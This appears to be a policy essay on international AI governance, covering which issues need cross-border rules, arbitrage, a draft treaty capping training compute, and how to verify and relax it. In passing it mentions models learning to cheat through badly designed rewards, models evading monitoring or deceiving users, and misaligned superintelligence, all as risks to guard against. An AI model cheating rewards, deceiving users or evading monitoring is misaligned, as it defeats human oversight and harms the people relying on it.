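Governance capacity is a government's ability to make rules and enforce them, which takes engineers, money, legal powers and often compute. The distribution of data centres is a rough indicator of how unevenly countries share this ability. In June 2025, high-income countries had 77% of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, which rent space to other firms, while low-income countries had less than 0.1%, according to the World Bank. A country with few engineers and no large data centre can pass a law requiring tests of frontier models, but it will struggle to run those tests itself.

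Interoperability here means that one country's rules, tests and labels work with another's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that incompatible national standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective. Pairs of countries can agree to accept each other's certificates, but twenty countries would need 190 such agreements, whereas one common standard would cover them all.

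These problems need different remedies. A harmful externality may need binding limits, and arbitrage may need a shared minimum standard. States can reduce gaps in capacity with training, money or joint testing, without making their laws uniform. A common file format is sometimes enough for interoperability. States can therefore gain by working together on an issue without needing a treaty.

### Results for nine policy areas

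| Policy area | What it deals with | Benefits of internationalising |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Supervising the companies that rent out large amounts of compute | Strong |
| Content provenance | Marks or records showing whether AI made an image, recording or text | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting and sharing reports of harm and near misses | Strong |
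| Risk management protocols | Developers' procedures for finding and limiting dangers | Strong |
| Data privacy | The use of personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Who can obtain advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of particular groups | Lower or mixed |

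"Lower or mixed" still allows some cooperation. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the study's partner organisations, summarises the study in *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, which recommends handling the last four areas nationally or with less internationalisation.

Content provenance and data provenance get opposite results, probably because they serve different purposes. Someone in one country can make a fake video of a politician in another and post it on a platform based in a third. If the three countries use different marks for AI-made content, the platform may not recognise the mark. Records of training data mostly help authors, artists and private individuals enforce their rights, which differ from country to country. A common format for these records would still be useful. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for technical standards like those of the International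 Organization for Standardization, proposes "nutrition labels" that would report an AI system's bias, energy use and data provenance in comparable form.

Risk ratings are also hard to compare. A foreign regulator can't easily tell how OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra compares with another company's top rating or with a "high-risk" category in national law. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that states agree on common risk categories. Its precedent is the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which lets authorities everywhere describe the severity of a nuclear accident in the same terms.

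ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, sorts the issues differently. Its list of matters that states might regulate internationally includes data privacy, as well as AI in warfare, which is outside Dennis and colleagues' nine areas. The disagreement over privacy arises partly because ITU groups it with cross-border data flows. A country can decide alone how long a hospital may keep patient records, but it needs other countries' help to protect them once the hospital sends them to a data centre abroad. Many policy areas include both kinds of rule, so the test works better on a particular rule than on a whole area.

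### Incident monitoring and bias mitigation

Comparing incident monitoring with bias mitigation shows how the factors can distinguish between issues. The ratings below illustrate the method and are not Dennis and colleagues' own.

| Factor | Incident monitoring | Bias mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border externalities | High: a fault that appears in one country may threaten users of the same model everywhere | Low to medium: most harm happens where an organisation uses the system, though imported models can bring bias with them |
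| Regulatory arbitrage | Low to medium: a firm can hide an incident more easily than it can move | Low: a bank or employer cannot move its local applicants abroad |
| Uneven governance capacity | High: many governments could not investigate a serious incident alone | Medium to high: many regulators lack the staff and data to test for bias |
| Interoperability | High: authorities cannot combine reports that use different definitions | Mixed: common measurements help, but countries disagree about what is fair |

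The main benefit of sharing incident reports is early warning. Suppose an update causes a coding model to delete customers' files, and two firms in each of ten countries report it. A national regulator that sees only two cases may blame the users, while anyone who sees all 20 will suspect the model. For this reason, Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that definitions of an incident should cover patterns as well as single events.

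Regulators can pool incident reports only if they define "incident" the same way, and at present they don't. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inconsistent definitions among its main findings, along with late detection and a capacity to respond that exists "on paper only". It also describes global harmonisation as challenging and disclosure as hard to encourage. A firm can evade a reporting duty by not disclosing an incident, and an international database would not change that unless national authorities could demand records and punish concealment.

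Most of the work of responding to AI incidents can stay national. Gomez and Machado want thresholds that identify which incidents need cross-border coordination to contain. A local consumer authority can deal with a shop's chatbot that quotes the wrong prices, but a model that breaks into computers in several countries needs a joint response because no single authority can secure all the machines.

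Countries can agree on the facts about bias and still disagree about the remedy. For example, a bank might use AI to approve loans for two groups of 100 applicants, where 60 people in group A would repay and 40 in group B would. A perfectly accurate model would approve 60 from group A and 40 from group B. One country's law might require equal approval rates, such as 50 from each group. The bank would then reject ten people in group A who would have repaid and accept ten in group B who would default. Another country might consider that discrimination. A shared label can report approval rates and errors for both groups, but each country still has to decide whether equal approval rates matter more than accuracy.

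Bias can also cross borders. A bank in Kenya may buy a model trained mostly on American data that misjudges Kenyan applicants. But the Kenyan regulator has authority over the bank and can bar it from using the model until the model performs well on local data. If the regulator lacks the expertise to check this, foreign help with testing would solve the problem without a global definition of fairness.

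There is a reasonable argument for going further. ITU puts human rights on its international list, and most states have already promised by treaty to oppose racial discrimination. That is a good basis for common principles, though states that accept these can still disagree about the loans. *Position* warns that detailed standards may shut out smaller firms and firms from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) unless the standards are open and cheap to adopt.

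### Chips and rented compute

Chip distribution and compute-provider oversight both concern the hardware behind AI, but only compute-provider oversight scores well. The most likely explanation is that they need different countries to take part.

The few countries that control the supply of advanced chips could restrict exports on their own, and most other states could add little by joining. The parties' aims also conflict, since China would be unlikely to sign an agreement meant to deny it those chips. It might sign one that limited both sides, but that would be a different policy. Some wider cooperation would still help, for example against smuggling through third countries, so a "mixed" result fits better than a low one.

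Rented compute is harder for a small group to control through its own laws. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud providers can already monitor how much compute each customer uses, because they bill for it. Providers could find out who the customer really is through know-your-customer checks like those banks make. They can also cut off a customer, whereas a company that has shipped chips has far less control over what happens to them.

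A customer can avoid one country's checks by renting compute in another, since compute is, as the World Bank describes it, highly tradable across borders. It can also split a training run among providers. Suppose a country requires providers to report any run above 100 units of compute, and a customer rents 40 units from each of three providers in different countries. The run uses 120 units, but no provider sees more than 40, so only shared records would reveal its full size. Training across distant data centres is technically awkward, so for now splitting runs is a bigger problem for future rules than for current ones.

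An agreement on compute providers could start with only the main providers' home states. These states could cover much of the market because most data-centre capacity is in richer countries. As capacity spread, they would have to add members, or customers could move to providers outside the agreement.

### How often AI firms move to escape regulation

Warnings about regulatory arbitrage are common. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "regulatory flight" for AI developers moving their activities to places with less burdensome rules. The United Nations University warns of an era of "AI governance arbitrage" and a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken their rules to compete for business. These arguments explain why a firm might move, but there is much less evidence that frontier AI developers have done so.

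Lancieri's *AI regulation* models regulation as a simple game between a government and technology companies. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies either adapt their products or try to evade the rules through arbitrage, depending on how badly the rules affect their business. The government can then tolerate some evasion or extend its rules across borders, neither of which requires a treaty.

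In Europe, OpenAI and Meta seem to have adapted to regulation and bargained over it, and neither moved a laboratory. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after adding privacy notices and controls. That May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the coming AI Act, but days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed, and has since filed the training summary that the Act required for Astra. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming regulatory uncertainty.

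One reason is that companies had to follow the rules to sell in the market. A developer that wants European customers has to meet European conditions wherever it trains its models, so it can't avoid them by moving a data centre. Rules that apply where training or internal testing happens are easier to escape, so regulatory arbitrage is a bigger concern for rules on development than for rules on sales.

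The European record is also a weak guide to how firms would respond to much stricter rules. Most risk management is still voluntary, so developers have had little reason to leave. A binding limit on the size of training runs would cost them far more than a privacy notice. Moving would be expensive too, since a frontier developer needs chips, staff and a great deal of electricity, but a costly enough rule could make it worthwhile. A company may also persuade a government to weaken its law just by threatening to move, and a count of relocations would miss that effect.

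If arbitrage turned out to be rare, the case for sharing incident reports would barely change, because it rests on early warning and common definitions. The case for overseeing compute providers would weaken only somewhat, because renting from another cloud company is much easier than moving a laboratory. The case for common limits on training would weaken most.

### Subsidiarity and the case for national control

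Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest level of government able to do a job should do it. Under the European Union's founding treaty, where the EU and its members share authority, the EU may act only if its members cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. Applied to AI, this principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants an international rule. Evidence that a problem exists in many countries is not enough, because each country might be able to solve it alone.

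Blomquist and colleagues give similar advice without using the word. They argue that an international agreement on a safety measure could waste time and resources if individual organisations can carry out the measure effectively. Pressing individual firms to solve a problem that needs several governments is equally wasteful.

They also describe a "local first" path that other technologies have followed. Nuclear safety began with national regulators, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to American reforms before it contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed in much the same way. For AI, governments could start with the laws and agencies they have, and later agree internationally on what worked.

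This path works only if early accidents are small enough to learn from. Three Mile Island frightened people but did not destroy a city. Blomquist and colleagues accept that advanced AI may pose fast-moving risks that cross borders, and that safety measures are likely to be much harder to add after deployment. Subsidiarity is a good rule for problems that governments can correct later, but waiting for national failures to show that a treaty is needed would be reckless when one of those failures could be a disaster that nobody can undo.

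Most uses of AI are far less dangerous than that, and national control is better for many of them because countries have different values. One country may let medical researchers use patient records unless a patient objects, while another requires consent first. Both policies are sensible, and people elsewhere gain nothing if a world body overrules one of them.

Legal systems differ as well. If an AI system gives a doctor bad advice, the injured patient might sue the hospital, sue the software company or claim from a public compensation fund, depending on the country. A uniform rule on who pays would have to fit all these arrangements or replace some of them. Local conditions matter just as much. A diagnostic system that works in a large teaching hospital may fail in a rural clinic with older scanners, and a local health authority is more likely to know which scanners its clinics use. ITU's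 list of candidates for national regulation follows this logic and includes health care, transport, finance, policing, courts, education, employment and consumer protection.

National control can also make it clearer who is responsible. Blomquist and colleagues worry that treating AI safety as a duty of the whole world could weaken the specific duties of leading developers and their governments. This concern seems right because most frontier developers are American, so a strong American law could reduce the danger from new models more than a declaration by 100 countries that have no frontier developers.

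Developing countries have their own reasons for caution. Blomquist and colleagues recall that many of them feared in climate negotiations that emissions limits would hold back their growth. To address this, the UN climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states have duties but richer ones must do more. Critics also argue that supposedly neutral global frameworks can let powerful states set the terms for everyone else. An AI agreement that imposed the same testing costs on a start-up in Nairobi as on OpenAI would deserve that criticism.

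A small state that imports all its AI can ban a foreign model, but it has little power to make the developer change it. Joining with its neighbours would give it a larger market to bargain with, which is one reason rules are sometimes best set regionally.

### Weakest links, best shots and totals

A public good is available to everyone, and one person's use of it does not leave less for others. Blomquist and colleagues treat much of the knowledge that safety research produces as a public good. The money, compute and specialists needed for that research are not public goods, since a researcher hired by one laboratory is unavailable to the rest.

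Countries have a reason to let others provide a public good. How much this matters, and who has to join an agreement, depends on how contributions combine. Blomquist and colleagues discuss three ways this can happen. If three states contribute 10, 6 and 2 units of effort, the results are as follows.

| How contributions combine | Result with 10, 6 and 2 | Result if the smallest contribution rises to 4 |
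|---|---|---|
| The total counts | 18 | 20 |
| The weakest link counts | 2 | 4 |
| The best shot counts | 10 | 10 |

Protecting model weights from theft is close to a weakest-link problem. Suppose three companies hold equally capable models, and the yearly chance of theft is 2% at two of them and 30% at the third. If these risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one model is about 33%. Halving the risk at both of the safer companies lowers this overall chance only to 31%, while halving the risk at the weakest lowers it to 18%. The better-protected companies might gain more by paying for their rival's security than by improving their own.

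Only the places that hold valuable weights need to guard them well, and so far there are few of them. If a company copies its model to data centres abroad, each one becomes another place where the weights could be stolen. Securing a model's weights also loses much of its value once an open-weight model is equally capable, because anyone can download that model instead. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month average gap suggests that this can happen quickly, at least for general capability. An agreement on securing weights would therefore protect only a temporary lead unless it also covered open release.

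Finding a safety technique is a best-shot problem. If one laboratory discovers a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, the others can adopt it. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that states should concentrate resources on key technical challenges. But nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed, so putting everything into one project can be a mistake. Five independent teams with a 20% chance each have a 67% chance of at least one success. Concentrating resources in a single large project is justified only if its chance of success is higher than that.

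Laboratories also have to use a safety technique once it has been discovered. If one laboratory refuses, everyone is exposed to the risks from its models, so adoption is a weakest-link problem even when discovery is not. States might leave the research to a few capable countries and focus their negotiations on an agreement to use the results.

The benefits of research funding depend on the total that all countries spend, and this is where the temptation to let others pay is strongest. If each $1 million of research brings five equal countries $400,000 each in benefits, together they gain $2 million, but a country that pays alone gets back less than half its money. All five would do better by sharing the bill. A country large enough to gain $1.2 million by itself would have reason to pay even if nobody else did. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group"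 for actors in this position, and the United States could be one. But a large country paying alone will usually fund less research than would benefit the world.

Safety research differs from an ordinary public good when it also makes AI more capable. Better tools for understanding a model's inner workings, for example, can help developers both supervise it and build a stronger one. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". A state in a close race may therefore keep its best safety work secret. The researchers suggest starting with work that states can share at less risk, such as testing procedures, plans for responding to incidents and mechanisms for shutting systems down. But some of the most important research, including work on how to supervise systems more capable than their overseers, is riskier to share.

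### Whether states would agree

The largest gap in the four-factor test is that it leaves out feasibility. The factors cover what states could gain from international rules, but not how likely governments are to sign an agreement, keep it and be able to check on one another.

Including the chance of success can reverse an order of priorities. Suppose an agreement to limit training would be worth 100 if it worked and has a 10% chance of success, while an agreement on incident reports would be worth 30 and has a 60% chance. After subtracting 5 for the effort of negotiating each one, the expected gain is 5 from the training agreement and 13 from the incident agreement. These numbers are invented, but states often have the most to gain from cooperating on the technologies they least want to give up. The calculation leaves out any benefit from a failed attempt. Negotiators who fail to limit training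 might still develop inspection methods that a later agreement could use.

The factors also do not measure severity. A labelling problem and a possible catastrophe can both have high cross-border externalities, although the catastrophe is far worse. Governments using the test also need to estimate how large and how likely the harm is, and they may disagree about both.

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, takes the most pessimistic view of feasibility. He argues that national interests, political incentives and timing problems make it nearly impossible to reach meaningful agreement before transformative AI arrives, and he would put most of the effort into improving how countries react once it does. Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that no existing body has made substantial progress on global AI governance and that most lack the power to constrain states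 or AI companies.

Leicht's argument is stronger for limits on development than for the other issues on the list. Britain and the United States have already tested a model together. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), the leaders of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, promised in 2024 to make their approaches to AI more interoperable, while accepting that those approaches may differ. That promise was easy to make because it left each country's policy intact. China belongs to neither arrangement, so they are poor evidence that rivals could agree on anything harder.

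Timing is difficult for any issue. Maas describes a dilemma named after the British scholar David Collingridge. When a technology is new, governments know too little about its effects to write good rules. By the time they know more, it is hard to control because it is widespread and many people depend on it. International lawyers have sometimes acted too soon, and Maas gives the example of debates in the 1950s about a treaty for the centre of the Earth. But he also notes that the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, was followed by decades of delay in governing nuclear weapons.

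This dilemma is less of a problem for incident monitoring than for most of the nine areas, because governments can begin collecting reports before they know which dangers will matter, and change the categories as they learn. Monitoring would also fit Leicht's advice, since countries can't react well to an emergency they hear about late.

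## Limits on computing power and training, and how to check them

A limit on training would require far more of governments than a shared system of incident reports, but it has the practical advantage that frontier models need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Algorithms and datasets are harder to track because anyone can copy them in seconds. Few firms make the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors. ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print these processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the memory they use. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new chips, though China is building its own supply chain and would have to open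 that to inspectors as well.

Rules can limit the number of chips or the size of a training run. Researchers measure that size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Because a chip has a known top speed, a limit on chips also limits how much training a developer can do in a given time. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick, need about a week to perform 10²² operations (a one followed by 22 zeros) and two years to perform 10²⁴.

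### A draft agreement against premature superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, want states to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which could take decades. They have written the full text of a treaty to bring about this halt. They accept that governments are unwilling to sign it today, and they call their numbers guesses. Readers who reject the aim can still use the text to see how much a binding limit would involve.

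The United States and China would lead the agreement. If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership, but it gives control to an Executive Council that would start with only those two countries as members and act by consensus. A technical body would keep the records, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

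Within 120 days, each member would have to locate all its clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place them in facilities open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models on them, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would still count until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to states outside the agreement.

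The limits on training depend on the size of the run.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report and approval |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

A developer planning a training run in the middle band would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model's abilities looked dangerous. It could also make exceptions for safe work, such as medical software or self-driving cars, even above the ceiling.

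The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, since nobody can recall published weights, but the separate limit on post-training would prevent large changes to them. That limit has become more important since Scher and colleagues proposed it, because post-training now takes a much larger share of the leading companies' compute.

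Models could still improve through better methods under a cap on compute, so the draft also bans some research. The ban covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, designs for faster AI chips, and ways to train a model across scattered sites. Members would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor this way. These controls on research are the most intrusive part of the plan. American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone produces it, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether that is constitutional. Even with these controls, a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers might escape notice.

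If one member suspects another of hiding a cluster, the suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If doubts remain, the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The Council can respond to a breach with closer monitoring, confiscation of chips or a call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. A state that takes them must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has ended, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

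This procedure is weakest against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either could block one on its own territory. Each could still monitor the other through its intelligence services and its inspectors at declared sites, but neither could force an inspection of a suspected secret site. Yet the draft lets any member use force on "credible evidence" without asking the Council first, at least in an emergency, so under its rules a member could find it easier to bomb an American or Chinese data centre than to inspect it.

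### Locating the chips

Verifying that a party is keeping an agreement starts with knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues set out a timetable for locating them, beginning with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
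| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The first two rows are realistic with today's methods. A site with 100,000 chips needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, along with substations and transmission lines that satellites can see. Intelligence agencies probably already know where most such sites are. Because most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, a quick search would find most of the world's AI chips even if it missed most clusters.

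To find middle-sized clusters, governments would depend on sales records from chipmakers and server companies, compulsory reporting, and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. These methods need no new technology, but they work only if the government wants to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips, and their timetable allows two years for clusters that the treaty text requires members to register within 120 days. A real agreement would have to extend that deadline or raise the 16-chip limit.

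### Establishing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they have to tell permitted work from banned training. The simplest reliable method is to switch the chips off and check that they stay off, and the draft requires this wherever other methods fail. But a switched-off cluster has no economic value, so most members would want a method that allows permitted work to continue.

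Training on many chips usually requires much faster connections between them than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could therefore fit slow network cables that allow a data centre to run a finished model but not train a new one. They could also monitor the data centre's power use and heat. These measures should work against ordinary training with 2025 methods. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from running a finished model, because a model spends much of that training producing answers, as it does for customers.

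Inspectors could also ask operators to declare each job, then rerun a random sample themselves. If 1% of the declared jobs were false, rerunning 300 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Inspectors would need the code and data for those jobs, which companies and armed forces would be reluctant to share. The draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites in exchange for more automated checks, but a rival may suspect that cheating is most likely at those sites.

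Better chips could make much of this unnecessary. A chip with tamper-resistant hardware could report what it was doing, or stop working unless several governments renewed its licence. In 2024, Aarne and others estimated that a version able to withstand secret tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and kept that estimate. Fitting the hardware to existing chips might take another one or two years, provided governments already knew where those chips were. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

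The draft also leaves members fairly free to run existing models. This seemed safe to Scher and colleagues in August 2025 because models then did not appear able to advance AI research much. That is no longer true, as OpenAI acknowledges that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. An agreement signed now would have to check what people use finished models for, and Scher and colleagues do not know how hard that would be.

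### Detecting hidden sites

A state that wanted to cheat would keep some chips off its register. Scher and colleagues believe that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which shows that chips can move without reliable records. Even the lower number would be enough to put 1,000 chips in each of 100 buildings, and a single building could then complete a banned run in 12 days. Each building's chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts, a hundredth of the power needed by the large site described above.

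Satellites would be of limited use against sites that size. They are better at finding a big data centre hidden inside something that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, because inspectors could visit every smelter the satellites spot. A state might bury the transmission lines, but the digging would be slow and visible from above. Software that makes chips report their location would help against smugglers, though owners could refuse to install it and a capable government could probably defeat it.

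People may be the best source of information about small sites. A secret project needs engineers, suppliers and electricians, and any of them could report it. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent them from reporting a breach, and would offer asylum to them and their families. These measures seem more likely to work in a country whose people fear superintelligence than in one where they see the project as a patriotic duty.

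The feasibility estimates come from people who want the agreement, and most of the proposed system is untried. Scher and colleagues' plan starts with declarations of large data centres, a hotline and advance notice of big training runs. The United States and China would test the checks on chip use only in the plan's third stage, before the ban took effect. The steps before the ban would be worth taking even if the ban never came, because they would show how much of the system works.

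### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Many states accept this as a condition of having civilian nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues want a similar bargain for AI, in which members could own chips as long as inspectors could monitor them. The precedent is good evidence that governments will let foreign inspectors into valuable facilities, and that cameras can handle much of the routine monitoring.

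Experience with nuclear inspections is weak evidence that inspectors could find secret AI projects. Nuclear material leaves radioactive traces, while a chip that has trained a banned model looks the same as one that has answered customers' emails. The amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, so AI inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

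Nuclear controls have also failed several times. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left the treaty and built its own. The IAEA's board approved stronger inspections for undeclared material only in 1997, 27 years after the treaty took effect. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues argue that it could not survive even one misaligned superintelligence. If so, AI controls would have to be more reliable than the nuclear system has been.

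Treaties between the superpowers may be a closer match, since the main problem is mutual suspicion between two leading states. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh the vehicles that came out. Under the later START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share data from missile tests. Both treaties limited large objects that were hard to hide. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other states could not reliably detect them. AI negotiators could likewise start with clusters of 10,000 chips or more and leave 16-chip clusters until inspectors have a realistic way to find them.

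### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year, according to research that Scher and colleagues use. If the treaty takes effect with its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, models become dangerous just above that size, and progress continues at the same rate, developers could train a dangerous model within the ceiling in less than a year.

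| Years after the treaty starts | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | Treatment under the original limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | At the ceiling |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | Needs approval |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | Needs approval |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | Needs approval |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | Needs approval |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | No report needed |

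By the fifth year, someone with 16 unregistered chips could train the model in three days without telling anyone. A run at the legal ceiling would then achieve what took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. For comparison, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, notes that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

The technical body could lower the limits every year to keep pace with progress. Its director-general could lower them immediately in response to a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to it. To offset five years of progress, though, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about a fifteenth of one H100, which a good gaming computer already exceeds. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This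 is their main reason for wanting to restrict research, and it is a strong one. Without some restraint on new methods, a compute cap would work for a few years at most.

The threefold rate is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the unreported run in the example would catch up after about seven years instead of a little over four. The experiment was tiny by frontier standards and used fairly easy questions, so this estimate is rough. The results still suggest that a research ban aimed at algorithms would miss most of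 the progress. Better data can come from collecting and filtering text, which is much harder to define as forbidden research. The draft's list of approved methods covers data curation, but only for runs large enough to need approval.

Progress may also have sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss, or log-perplexity, of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

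This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because a model's loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they find better methods. A cap would stop only the increase in compute. OpenAI credits the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The data cover just 13 models from one company, tested on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this possible but doubtful. Still, a treaty that assumed steady threefold progress could be badly out of date by its first review, which the draft schedules for the third year.

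### Limits on loss or ability

A limit could apply to the result of training instead of the compute used. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes basing the limit on loss. Developers would promise not to train models below an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough. Better algorithms would not weaken this limit, because it would apply however little compute a model needed to reach that loss.

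Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pre-training and does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家 gives the figures Kaplan used for several OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch capabilities index.

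| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pre-training alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He would combine several checks, including ability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors based at the companies. He would also make developers wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

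Kaplan's mixture is the better guide to danger, but it would be harder to put in a treaty. Loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into tokens, so two countries would have to agree on both. Ability tests give results only after much of the training is over. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Compute seems most useful as a trigger for inspecting a training run, with other tests used to decide whether the run may continue.

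### Ending a limit

States will hesitate to accept a limit if they cannot see how it might end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied this problem for a cap on training compute signed by China and the NATO countries. Many of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed explain how a member can leave, but none defines when the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end.

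Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the cap by four criteria, which he ranks. The first is accuracy, or how well a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. The second is preservation of sovereignty, or how much freedom states keep to change their minds. The third is verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that a condition has been met. The fourth is precedent, or whether similar conditions have worked before.

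| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the cap | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
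| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

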